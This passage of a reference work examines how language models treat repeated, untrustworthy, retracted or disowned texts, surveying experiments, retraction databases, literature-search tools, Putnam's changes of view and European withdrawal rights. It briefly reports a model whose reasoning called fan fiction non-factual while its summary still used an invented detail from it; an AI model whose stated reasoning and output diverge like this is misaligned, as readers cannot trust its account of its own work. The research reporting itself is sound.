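P(A) is the probability that the model gives the detail in table A. If this is 50% without sources and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, SP is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference the model had for the detail itself. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders, since models tend to favour one position.

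Most models favoured information from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But this order reversed when the table from the less favoured source appeared twice. Repeating one social media user's table moved the preference by an average of 30 points, and all 13 models then favoured it over the government's. Showing the table twice under two users' names moved the preference by 34 points. Naming both users above a single copy moved it by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. Repeating the text therefore affected the models much more than increasing the number of people supporting it.

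Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. They reduced

L = λ D(f(U) ‖ g(U)) + (1 − λ) D(f(U) ‖ g(R)).

Here f is the original model, g is the copy in training, U is a prompt with no repetition and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first part keeps the new model close to the old one on ordinary prompts, and the second makes the new model's answer to R match the old model's answer to U. λ is 0.2, which gives most of the weight to the second part. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5%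 of its original preference between sources.

A search tool can also remove duplicates before the model receives them. This would have solved the problem in the experiment, where the copies were identical, but copies of an essay on real websites differ in small ways. The experiment used short tables and forced the models to choose without reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary conversations.

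The ranking of sources could lead a model to discount repudiations. If a newspaper profile repeats an author's old view and the author's own blog rejects it, a general preference for newspapers favours the profile, even though the author is the better source on what they now think. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend their ranking as a standard, and they note that no order of sources is right in every context.

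### Recognising a poor source and using it anyway

A label on a disowned text may also fail because the model takes note of it and repeats the text's claims regardless. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found this pattern with unreliable sources. They generated documents about invented subjects in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, web forums, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy writing, and labelled each with a web address. They gave the models three tasks, always with a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources:

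1. Answer a factual question when the only relevant document is untrustworthy. The model should decline to answer.
2. Answer a question when a good source and a poor one disagree. The model should follow the good one.
3. Write a factual summary from a good source and a poor one. The model should use nothing that appears only in the poor one.

The results below are for fan fiction as the poor source, with *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as the good one in the second and third tasks.

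| Model | Failed to decline | Wrong when sources disagreed | Used the fan fiction in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia when the two sources disagreed, so it could distinguish them. But when it had only the fan fiction, it almost never declined to answer. In one summary task, Gemini's reasoning included "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source", but its summary still mentioned a grant programme that existed only in the story.

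These results suggest that a search tool should fetch the author's later statement as well as attach a warning to a disowned essay, so the model has something better to use. The comparison with fan fiction is imperfect, because a disowned essay is an excellent source for what its author once argued. Ahdritz and Kleiman didn't test outdated documents and expected those to be harder. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better at acting on such warnings.

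### Looking up a paper's standing

For scientific papers, a program can look up whether a paper has been retracted instead of leaving the model to judge. Thelwall concludes that models have little ability to recognise retracted studies unless they check online, and the 21-chatbot study covered by Retraction Watch advises against using chatbots to screen out retracted papers.

The main source for such lookups is the Retraction Watch database. Crossref, the organisation where publishers register permanent identifiers (DOIs) for their papers, bought it in September 2023 and made it free to the public. According to Crossref's documentation page *Retraction Watch*, the database gains new entries every working day and includes many retractions that publishers never reported to Crossref. It now holds more than 67,000 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*. Each entry gives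 the date, the reason and the type of notice (retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement). Coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete.

A program that checks the citations in a model's answer could work like this:

1. Find the DOI of each cited paper, or search by title and authors if the answer doesn't give one.
2. Look for notices from both the publisher and Retraction Watch. Crossref records which of them supplied each notice, and the same retraction may appear twice.
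3. Read the type of notice, its date and the reason.
4. Add this information to the context and print a warning beside the citation.

The second step matters because either source can miss a retraction. In *Retracted articles*, a thread on the forum for Zotero, a reference manager, a user points out that a paper may be listed as retracted in only one source and asks that Zotero check both.

The third step guards against a mistake that OpenAlex made. The index admitted in a notice to its users, *Retractions data update* (Portenoy, 2024), that it had labelled about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only received corrections or expressions of concern. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* traces the mislabelling to a field that allowed only "yes" or "no", and warns that the error also affected other tools that draw on OpenAlex. A yes-or-no field would suit authors' repudiations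 even less, because they are often partial.

### What literature-search tools do

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four commercial AI tools that search and summarise research papers, using questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. None of the answers noted a retraction.

| Tool | Retracted papers cited, out of 21 | The company's response |
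|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 | Added retraction data from several sources |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | Does not automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
| Perplexity | 11 | Does not claim to be fully accurate |
| Elicit | 5 | Removes papers that OpenAlex flags and is adding other sources |

When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited 5 of the papers instead of 18. Adding data that was already public made a large improvement, though Consensus still cited almost a quarter of the papers. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told the magazine that even his database isn't comprehensive, because people have to check the entries by hand.

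Hammer tested the July 2025 version of Consensus and found that its overviews included 6 of 15 retracted papers without a warning. Its answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each of 75 questions twice, and for 19 of them they marked one answer right and the other wrong. Hammer suggests that research tools may do badly because some rely on their own databases and don't update them often enough.

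Having the right data doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches the reader. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports testing several tools on a famous retracted paper and on one whose retraction had attracted little notice. Ai2's tool explained the famous retraction but missed the lesser-known one, probably because it relied on what other papers had written about the first. Undermind caught only the lesser-known retraction, because its record of that paper's title included the word "RETRACTED" and its record of the famous paper's title did not. Scite's search index correctly flagged a retracted paper, but its AI assistant summarised the paper without passing on the warning.

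Tay uploaded a copy of the paper with "RETRACTED" stamped across the pages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM and asked for a summary. None of them mentioned the retraction. He recommends that tools extract the DOI from each uploaded file and use it to check for a retraction, since a reader may have saved the file before the journal withdrew the paper.

A link to the publisher's site gives readers another chance to notice a retraction, but only if they follow it. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test by MSK Library, a medical library, in which Consensus returned a retracted article without a warning but linked to the publisher's page, which had one.

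Some tools avoid the problem by leaving retracted papers out of the search results. Tay says that Scopus AI and the Web of Science Research Assistant do this, and he recommends it as the default, with an option to include retracted papers under a clear warning. Filtering helps someone who wants reliable evidence on a medical treatment, but it would be a bad default for essays and philosophy, where readers often want the disowned text. All these results come from early versions of the tools, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the versions in use in late 2026.

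### Scoring a report's citations

Chauhan proposes a score for AI systems that write research reports:

Rₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim).

If a report cites nothing in support of its claims, the denominator is 1. Suppose a report has 40 supporting citations, including 3 to retracted papers with no warning. Its score is 1 − 3/40 = 0.925. If the report didn't rely on the three papers and explained that journals had retracted them, it would score 1.

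A score of 0.925 is poor. Retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly from the literature might score about 0.998 without checking anything, according to Chauhan. A score of 0.998 means one unflagged retracted paper in every 500 citations, while the example's 0.925 means one in about 13. Human authors occasionally make the same mistake. Among the 10.5 million biomedical papers that Mohasel Arjomandi examined, 2.1% cited at least one paper that a journal had already retracted, and some of those may have mentioned the retraction. The score is most useful on subjects where retractions are common, since a careless system would do well almost anywhere else.

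The score also misses some problems. Adding 60 sound citations to the example would raise it to 1 − 3/100 = 0.97, even if the main conclusion still depended on the three retracted papers. Chauhan counts only citations that support a claim, which discourages padding with irrelevant references but not with relevant ones. Invented references wouldn't lower the score either, since no database lists them as retracted. In the earlier test on stem cell papers, DeepSeek-V3 usually made up a reference and hardly ever used a retracted paper, so it would have scored close to 1. A fair evaluation should also check whether the cited papers exist and whether the conclusions hold without the retracted ones.

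### Books, essays and posts

No comparable registry covers authors' changes of mind. The Retraction Watch database includes preprints, book chapters and conference papers as well as journal articles, according to Typefi's *What is the Retraction Watch database?*, but it records formal notices. Most essays and posts have neither a DOI nor a journal that could issue such a notice. Kahneman commented on his priming chapter under a blog post, and his publisher didn't withdraw the book, so a lookup wouldn't flag the chapter.

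A search tool would have to look for the repudiation in places such as the author's website, later prefaces and interviews. For Yudkowsky's 1998 essay, it would have to run a second search to find his homepage, then compare the essay's date with the years he disowns. The copy of the essay may not be dated, and a search for the essay's subject is unlikely to return the homepage. If the second search finds no repudiation, the tool can report that, but it can't conclude that the author still agrees with the essay.

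## What is owed to authors who have changed their minds?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam changed his mind in print so often that a search for his opinions can return several that contradict each other. His best-known reversal concerned functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state, such as pain, is the role it plays in an organism rather than the material it is made of. Putnam proposed a version of the theory in the 1960s and published a book against it in 1988. A language model that mentions only one of these positions may be unfair to him, his readers, his critics and people who still hold the view he gave up.

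### Three questions about Putnam

If someone asks what Putnam argued in 1967, the answer should come from the paper he published that year, which he reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). It mainly argued against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain, so the theory requires a kind of physical state that all their brains can be in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Its supporters also had to make the same claim about every other psychological state. If hunger were physically different in an octopus and a mammal, the theory would fail.

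Putnam proposed that pain is instead a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled the organism as a probabilistic automaton, a machine defined by a table of two sets of probabilities:

p(next state | current state, sensory input) and p(behaviour | current state, sensory input).

Two creatures made of different materials can have the same machine table, so they can share a state such as pain. A fair summary should also include how cautiously Putnam presented this idea. He called it an empirical hypothesis, admitted that it was vague, and described working it out and verifying it as "Utopian". He also pointed out that it was compatible with souls, since a body and a soul together could be such a machine.

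In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that mental states can't be computational states. Much of the argument is about meaning, as Ian Hacking explained in his 1989 review in the London Review of Books. Putnam's earlier functionalism required the program in a person's head to contain everything that a thought means. But he had come to believe that the meaning of "water" depends partly on the liquid being H₂O, even for people in 1611 who had no idea of hydrogen. People on an imaginary planet whose rivers contain a different chemical would mean something else by the word, even if exactly the same things were going on in their heads.

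Many summaries stop at Putnam's rejection of functionalism in 1988, which is accurate as far as it goes but misleading about his views in 2014. In *What Wiki Doesn't Know About Me* (2014), he complained that Wikipedia's description of his views "could well have been written in 1999". By 2014 he was calling himself a "liberal functionalist". He again accepted that the right functional capacities are what matter for the mind, whatever they are made of. But he no longer insisted that these capacities lie entirely inside the brain or amount to computation, and he was willing to describe them with words like "refers to".

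Summaries of a living author's views also go out of date. *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, an essay on Hilary Putnam's reversal, reports that "today" he has little patience for the computational version of the theory or the philosophical agenda behind it. A model trained on this sentence without the essay's date can't determine when "today" was.

In the 2014 post, Putnam also withdrew an argument from his 1999 book *The Threefold Cord* against qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. He had assumed that anyone who believes in qualia must hold that two of them are identical whenever they seem identical. But shade A can look the same as shade B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different. Since two things identical to a third must be identical to each other, he had concluded that talk of qualia makes no sense. He later decided that the assumption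 was his own mistake, because brain science might show that two qualia differ even when the person can't tell them apart. He credited the philosopher Ned Block with changing his mind. He also changed his view of mental representations and regretted having "sneered" at talk of them.

Whether functionalism is true depends on what minds are like, and Putnam's change of view is only a small part of the answer. "No, its inventor rejected it" would be a poor argument even if it fully described his views. A fair answer would give the argument from octopuses, the objection from meaning and the replies of people who still defend the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalism was most prominent in the last third of the twentieth century, a period that includes the years after Putnam turned against it. Hacking thought Putnam's 1988 book might disturb cognitive scientists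 less than they expected. Putnam had wanted functionalism to be the one true account of the mind's place in nature, whereas they mostly used it to describe their work loosely.

### The case for four rules

Someone designing a model's answers could follow one of four simple rules. The rule most generous to authors is to defer to their latest word. People usually know best what they now think, and a model that attributes an abandoned opinion to a living person misrepresents that person to everyone who asks. The rule also rewards honesty. Scientists who lose confidence in their own findings already tend to keep quiet, and they would have even less reason to speak up if nobody noticed.

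Refusing to accept a change of mind can also be an injustice in itself. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Someone who dismisses a young woman's new opinion because he thinks young women follow fashions wrongs her in this way. Doubting a politician whose new opinion wins votes is different, because the doubt is about his incentives. A model that repeats an author's old view because it appears more often than the new one in the training corpus doesn't fit Fricker's definition either, unless prejudice affected what went into the corpus. The author is still in much the same position, because her change of mind had no effect on the answer.

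A second rule treats a repudiation only as evidence about the claim. Whether a theory is true doesn't depend on who believes it, and people who still hold the abandoned view shouldn't lose an argument because a famous ally has left. The rule also accounts for the strength of the evidence, as the calculations earlier in this reference did. But it is a poor guide to the author's opinion. If Putnam sincerely says he no longer believes something, that settles what he thinks, even if it is weak evidence about minds.

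A third rule is to treat a published text as separate from its author. Literary critics have debated a version of this rule since 1946, when W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in *The Intentional Fallacy* that a poem belongs to the public and should not be judged by its author's intentions. E. D. Hirsch disagreed, arguing in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that a text means what its author meant by it. But he also discussed Matthew Arnold, who left his poem *Empedocles on Etna* out of an 1853 collection and explained in the preface what was wrong with it. Hirsch thought that Arnold's attitude to the poem had changed but its meaning had not. Both sides can therefore agree that nothing Putnam wrote in 2014 alters what he argued in 1967.

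This rule protects critics in particular. If a model described only Putnam's later views, the philosophers who objected to the 1967 paper would seem to have attacked a position nobody held. Block would also get no credit for changing Putnam's mind.

The principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson made central to his account of interpretation, tells an interpreter to assume that a speaker is mostly consistent and reasonable. An interpreter who applies it to Putnam's whole career may read his doubts of 1988 back into the paper of 1967, and so hide the change. It works better when applied to one period at a time. Charity also helps explain the change itself, since Putnam's reputation for switching positions can sound like a personal quirk to someone who hasn't read his reasons.

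The last rule is to report every view with its date. "In 1967 he argued this, in 1988 he argued against it, and by 2014 he accepted a looser version" is accurate, and nobody has to decide which view is best. But a short answer can't include every opinion from a career of more than fifty years, so someone still has to choose which to include. A date is also little comfort to a person known mainly for one regrettable essay written at nineteen if every answer about them mentions it.

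### Testing the rules

Putnam's case is easy in one respect, because he changed his mind freely and explained why. Galileo's oath shows how the rules work when someone forces a recantation. A third case is a politician with an awkward record, such as a senator who wrote columns in favour of a war and disowns them during an election campaign.

The fourth test is a disavowal that the author never made. In 1915 a Baptist newspaper in Boston printed the evangelist Lady Hope's account of visiting Charles Darwin shortly before his death. She described him as distressed at what people had made of the "unformed ideas" of his youth. Darwin's daughter Henrietta, who was with him when he died, later denied that he had ever recanted any of his scientific views.

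| Case | The latest word governs | Repudiation is only evidence | The text stands apart | Report every view with its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's reasoned changes | Gives his view in 2014 but not the argument that made him famous | Weighs his reasons, but may never state what he thinks | Gives the 1967 argument but not the later ones | Works, if the list goes beyond 1988 |
| Galileo's oath | Makes him a believer in a motionless Earth | Gives the oath almost no weight | Keeps the case he made in print | Misleads unless the entry mentions the threat |
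| The senator's columns | Lets him replace his record | Allows for his incentive to say it | Keeps the columns but ignores a change that may be sincere | Lets voters compare the dates |
| Lady Hope's story | Fails completely | Gives it little weight, once someone checks the source | Unaffected | Lists an invented view as Darwin's |

Following an author's latest statement does worst as a rule, because it doesn't protect against statements that are forced, self-serving or fake. It is still the right rule for finding out what an author now thinks, once someone has established that the statement is genuine and was made freely. A dated list of an author's statements needs the same two checks. The entry "1633: renounced the motion of the Earth" is accurate, but it gives most readers the wrong idea because it omits that Galileo was forced to recant.

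The senator is the hardest of the four cases because he may be sincere. To be fair to him, an answer has to include his new position and his reasons. It also has to include the columns, and perhaps how he voted at the time, to be fair to voters, since a change of opinion doesn't undo a vote. He could fairly complain if a model said he still supports the war, but not if it said he once did.

It is harder to check that a disavowal is genuine when software can imitate the author. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-3 trained further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Participants saw Dennett's answer to a question alongside four from the model and had to pick his. Readers of a philosophy blog chose correctly 48% of the time and experts on Dennett 51%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The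 participants had only the text to go on, and GPT-3 is now very old. A forged disavowal in an author's style would probably be harder to recognise today, so where a statement was published matters more than whether it sounds like the author.

### Do models report changes of view correctly?

No study described here tested whether models correctly report how a named author's published views changed. The nearest evidence comes from simulations of ordinary people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the United Kingdom. The participants rated their agreement with a statement on each of three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they then read three Reddit comments, rated their agreement again and judged how convincing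 each comment was. The researchers gave each model the same comments and a description of each participant, including their first answer, and asked it to simulate that person's responses.

They measured the errors in two ways. If hᵢ is a person's final answer and mᵢ is the model's version of it, then over n answers

average difference = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ), and average error = (1/n) Σ |hᵢ − mᵢ|.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average difference. A model that is one point too high for half the people and one point too low for the other half has an average difference of zero but an average error of one point. Five of the six models had no statistically clear average difference, but their average errors ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.82 for GPT-5 Mini on a five-point scale. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference of all six models. Llama 3.3 70B had a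 clear bias and the largest average error, at 0.90 points.

The simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real people did, but usually by less. Most models also gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to the participants' own. When the researchers withheld people's first answers and had the models guess them from age, personality and similar details, all six got the group's starting and final opinions wrong.

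This study doesn't show whether a model would describe Putnam's career correctly. The participants were anonymous, so a model could not have learned their opinions in training, and they changed their minds within minutes after reading a few comments. The models also had to predict reactions, whereas Putnam's changes of mind are already on record. If the bias towards neutral answers carries over to authors, a model might make both an author's early enthusiasm and its later rejection sound milder than they were. It would be worth testing this, and whether quoting the author's own words helps as much as participants' real first answers did here.

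Models also tend to keep following a person's earlier preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on invented users, each with about six months of conversations with an assistant. One user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive, and she never announces the change. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which matches her old preference. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong options, a quarter of them would match the old preference, but the share was higher for all 25 models. The best model answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversations.

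An author who publishes a repudiation gives a model much more explicit evidence of the change than these users did. When Li and colleagues added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points. Authors who drift away from a view without announcing it are more like the chief executive.

The opposite mistake is to invent a change of mind. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares real survey respondents with simulated ones. When researchers asked real people the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of the answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. With a model from the Qwen family, the rate was 14.9–18.1% for existing simulation methods and 7.4% for the paper's new method. With a Gemma model, nearly every method produced fewer crossings than real people did, and the new method's rate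 was only 0.4%. How often a simulated person appears to change their mind can therefore depend more on the model and method than on the person being simulated.

Models can also state an opinion without saying whose it is. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports that models answering questions about documents presented an opinion about TikTok, which a senator had given at a hearing, as an uncontested statement. If models do the same with a philosopher's claim, a later repudiation can't correct the answer, because the answer doesn't mention the philosopher.

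Describing an earlier period on its own terms is also difficult. *TimeChara* (2024) tests models on playing fictional characters at a particular moment. In its main example, a fifth-year Harry Potter mentions his future wife. A model asked to speak as Putnam in 1967 could similarly bring in his later doubts. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that further training on old prose made a model's imitations good enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real period prose. They tentatively conclude that a model may need to be trained on period writing from the start. Quoting the 1967 paper avoids most of this problem.

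### Should an AI learn from a person's younger self?

Accurate attribution would satisfy Putnam's complaint about Wikipedia, but some authors want more. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, keeps all his opinions on his website, including those he held in 1995. Downes (2026) asks whether an AI, or a human, should learn from "the 1995 version of me", and whether he should have the right to retract those views if an AI has already taken them in. He was commenting on an article about "time collapse", its term for when a record made for one moment remains available for any use after that moment has passed.

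He writes that an AI gives all his opinions equal weight. In practice, a widely copied opinion from 1995 could easily count for more than a recent one. He admits that the problem is old, since outdated textbooks left him thinking as a child that French West Africa still existed. But a reader can at least check a textbook's publication date.

Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 North American novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers for *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*. One novelist didn't want past books in training data because "I want to always evolve and become a better writer", and feared that a model would leave them stuck in an old voice. Another writer had published throughout their gender transitions. They were comfortable with people reading the old work online, where its date and other context accompany it,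 and added that "readers are really smart". But they feared that a model would remove that context and that someone could then use the work against their community.

Not everyone values their old work in this way. A poet in the same study would hold back some writing until they had got the value out of it, and would then mind less about giving it up. Some of the writers were ambivalent or positive about training in general. A novelist who had never used a language model was delighted to think they had influenced how one works, and thought this might give them a bigger place in history than an encyclopedia entry would.

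The interviews show the range of opinion among writers but not how common each view is. Gero and colleagues asked about training in general, not specifically about work the writers had disowned, and most objections concerned consent, payment and respect. Authors who still agree with everything they wrote can object on the same grounds. Only those who have changed their minds can complain that a model may present their old views as their current ones.

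All the writers felt they had no control. One novelist found their work in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers used for training, then emailed their agent and learned that dozens of others had sent the same email that week. Authors often can't find out whether a developer has used their work. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue that the current protests are fundamentally about this lack of disclosure, because creators can't exercise their economic or moral rights over a use they don't know about.

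### Legal rights to withdraw

A few legal systems give authors a right to withdraw published work because they no longer agree with it. The right is clearest in Germany and France, and EU data protection law partly overlaps with it.

| Right | Who can use it | What it costs | Does it reach model training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German revocation for changed conviction | The author, and heirs in narrow circumstances | Compensation to the publisher | Only where the developer's permission depends on the author's contract, and perhaps not even then |
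| French right to reconsider or withdraw | The author | Compensation to the publisher in advance | Much the same |
| EU rules on accuracy and erasure | Any living person whom the data identify | Normally nothing | Clearly covers answers about the person, but regulators differ on the model itself |

Section 42 of the German Copyright Act lets authors revoke the rights they granted to a publisher or other user if the work no longer reflects their conviction and they can't reasonably be expected to let its exploitation continue. The author must pay appropriate compensation, covering at least the publisher's expenses, apart from those for uses it has already made. The revocation normally takes effect only after the author pays those expenses or provides security for them. Authors can't waive the right in advance. Heirs can use it only if the author was entitled to revoke before dying and either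 was prevented from doing so or left instructions in a will.

Article L121-4 of the French Intellectual Property Code gives authors a right "de repentir ou de retrait", to reconsider a work or withdraw it, even after publication. The author must first compensate the publisher for the resulting loss. In 1991 France's highest civil court refused to let an illustrator use the right to get better pay, because its purpose is to protect an author's moral interests, not financial ones. Software authors can't use it.

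Both rights apply against someone who acquired rights from the author. A developer that copied an essay from the web usually has no contract with the author, so the author has nothing to revoke. EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. For work on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable. It can stop later copying, but it doesn't require developers to withdraw models they have already trained, and it doesn't bind research organisations, which have a separate exception. The right to make the reservation may also belong to the publisher rather than the author.

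In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a related right, which lets authors revoke rights that a publisher isn't using, and held that a simple sublicence can continue after the main licence has ended. If courts applied the same reasoning to changed convictions, a developer that had licensed an essay from the publisher could keep using it even after the author had paid to take it back.

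Downes couldn't rely on such a right in Canada, where copyright law protects an author's name and the integrity of a work but includes no right to withdraw it. His website also carries a Creative Commons licence, and the standard Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for people who follow their terms.

Data protection law better fits the complaint about old and current selves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. In 2017, in a case about the exam script of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A wrong answer accurately records what the candidate knew, so he can't use data protection law to correct it afterwards. By the same reasoning, an essay from 1995 accurately records what its author thought in 1995,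 but the statement "Downes believes this", based on that essay, may well be inaccurate.

The GDPR also lets people complete incomplete data by adding a statement, which is close to the rule of reporting every view with its date. Erasure is harder to obtain. A change of mind isn't one of the listed grounds, but a person can object to the processing. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, historical research and archiving in the public interest. The regulation doesn't protect people who have died, such as Putnam.

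Regulators have disagreed about whether these rights apply to the model itself. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority said that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights concern its inputs and outputs. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. Even where the rights apply to the model, the unlearning methods described earlier don't reliably remove what it has learned, so correcting its answers is more realistic.

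### The archival objection

Historians and archivists have reason to worry about any right to remove work from training data. A student of early online education would want to know what Downes thought in 1995, and the people most eager to use such a right might be those with the most to hide, like the senator. The loss would also grow as more people learned about the past from chatbots. Gero and colleagues cite Desai and others, who argue that selecting training data shapes how people experience history and culture, much as selecting documents shapes an archive.

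One reply is that leaving a text out of a training corpus doesn't remove it from libraries or the web. A model can still retrieve it when someone asks, and the retrieved copy is more likely to include a date. This answers much of the objection for readers who already know the text exists, but little of it for those who would only have come across its ideas in an answer the model gave without retrieving anything.

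Archives also restrict access to some of their holdings, for example by sealing private letters for decades. Gero and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal by Jo and Gebru to bring such practices to machine learning, including letting people mark how sensitive their data is and who may use it. Such restrictions seem reasonable for a teenager's diary posted on a forgotten blog. They are harder to justify for a book that other people have already criticised, taught and built on, because those people would lose part of the record of their own work too.

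The author who wrote through their transitions replies instead that a training corpus isn't enough like an archive. A good archive keeps a document's date and origin, but training often separates the text from both. The author and the archivist both want that information kept. Keeping the text with its date and the author's later statement would meet the complaint about misrepresentation, but not the objections of writers who don't want to contribute to a commercial product at all.

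Permanent removal also makes no allowance for authors who change their minds again. Arnold put *Empedocles on Etna* back into print in 1867, explaining that Robert Browning had asked him to. Putnam returned to a form of functionalism more than twenty years after rejecting it. Under both German and French law, an author who withdraws a work and later decides to publish it again must first offer it to the original publisher.
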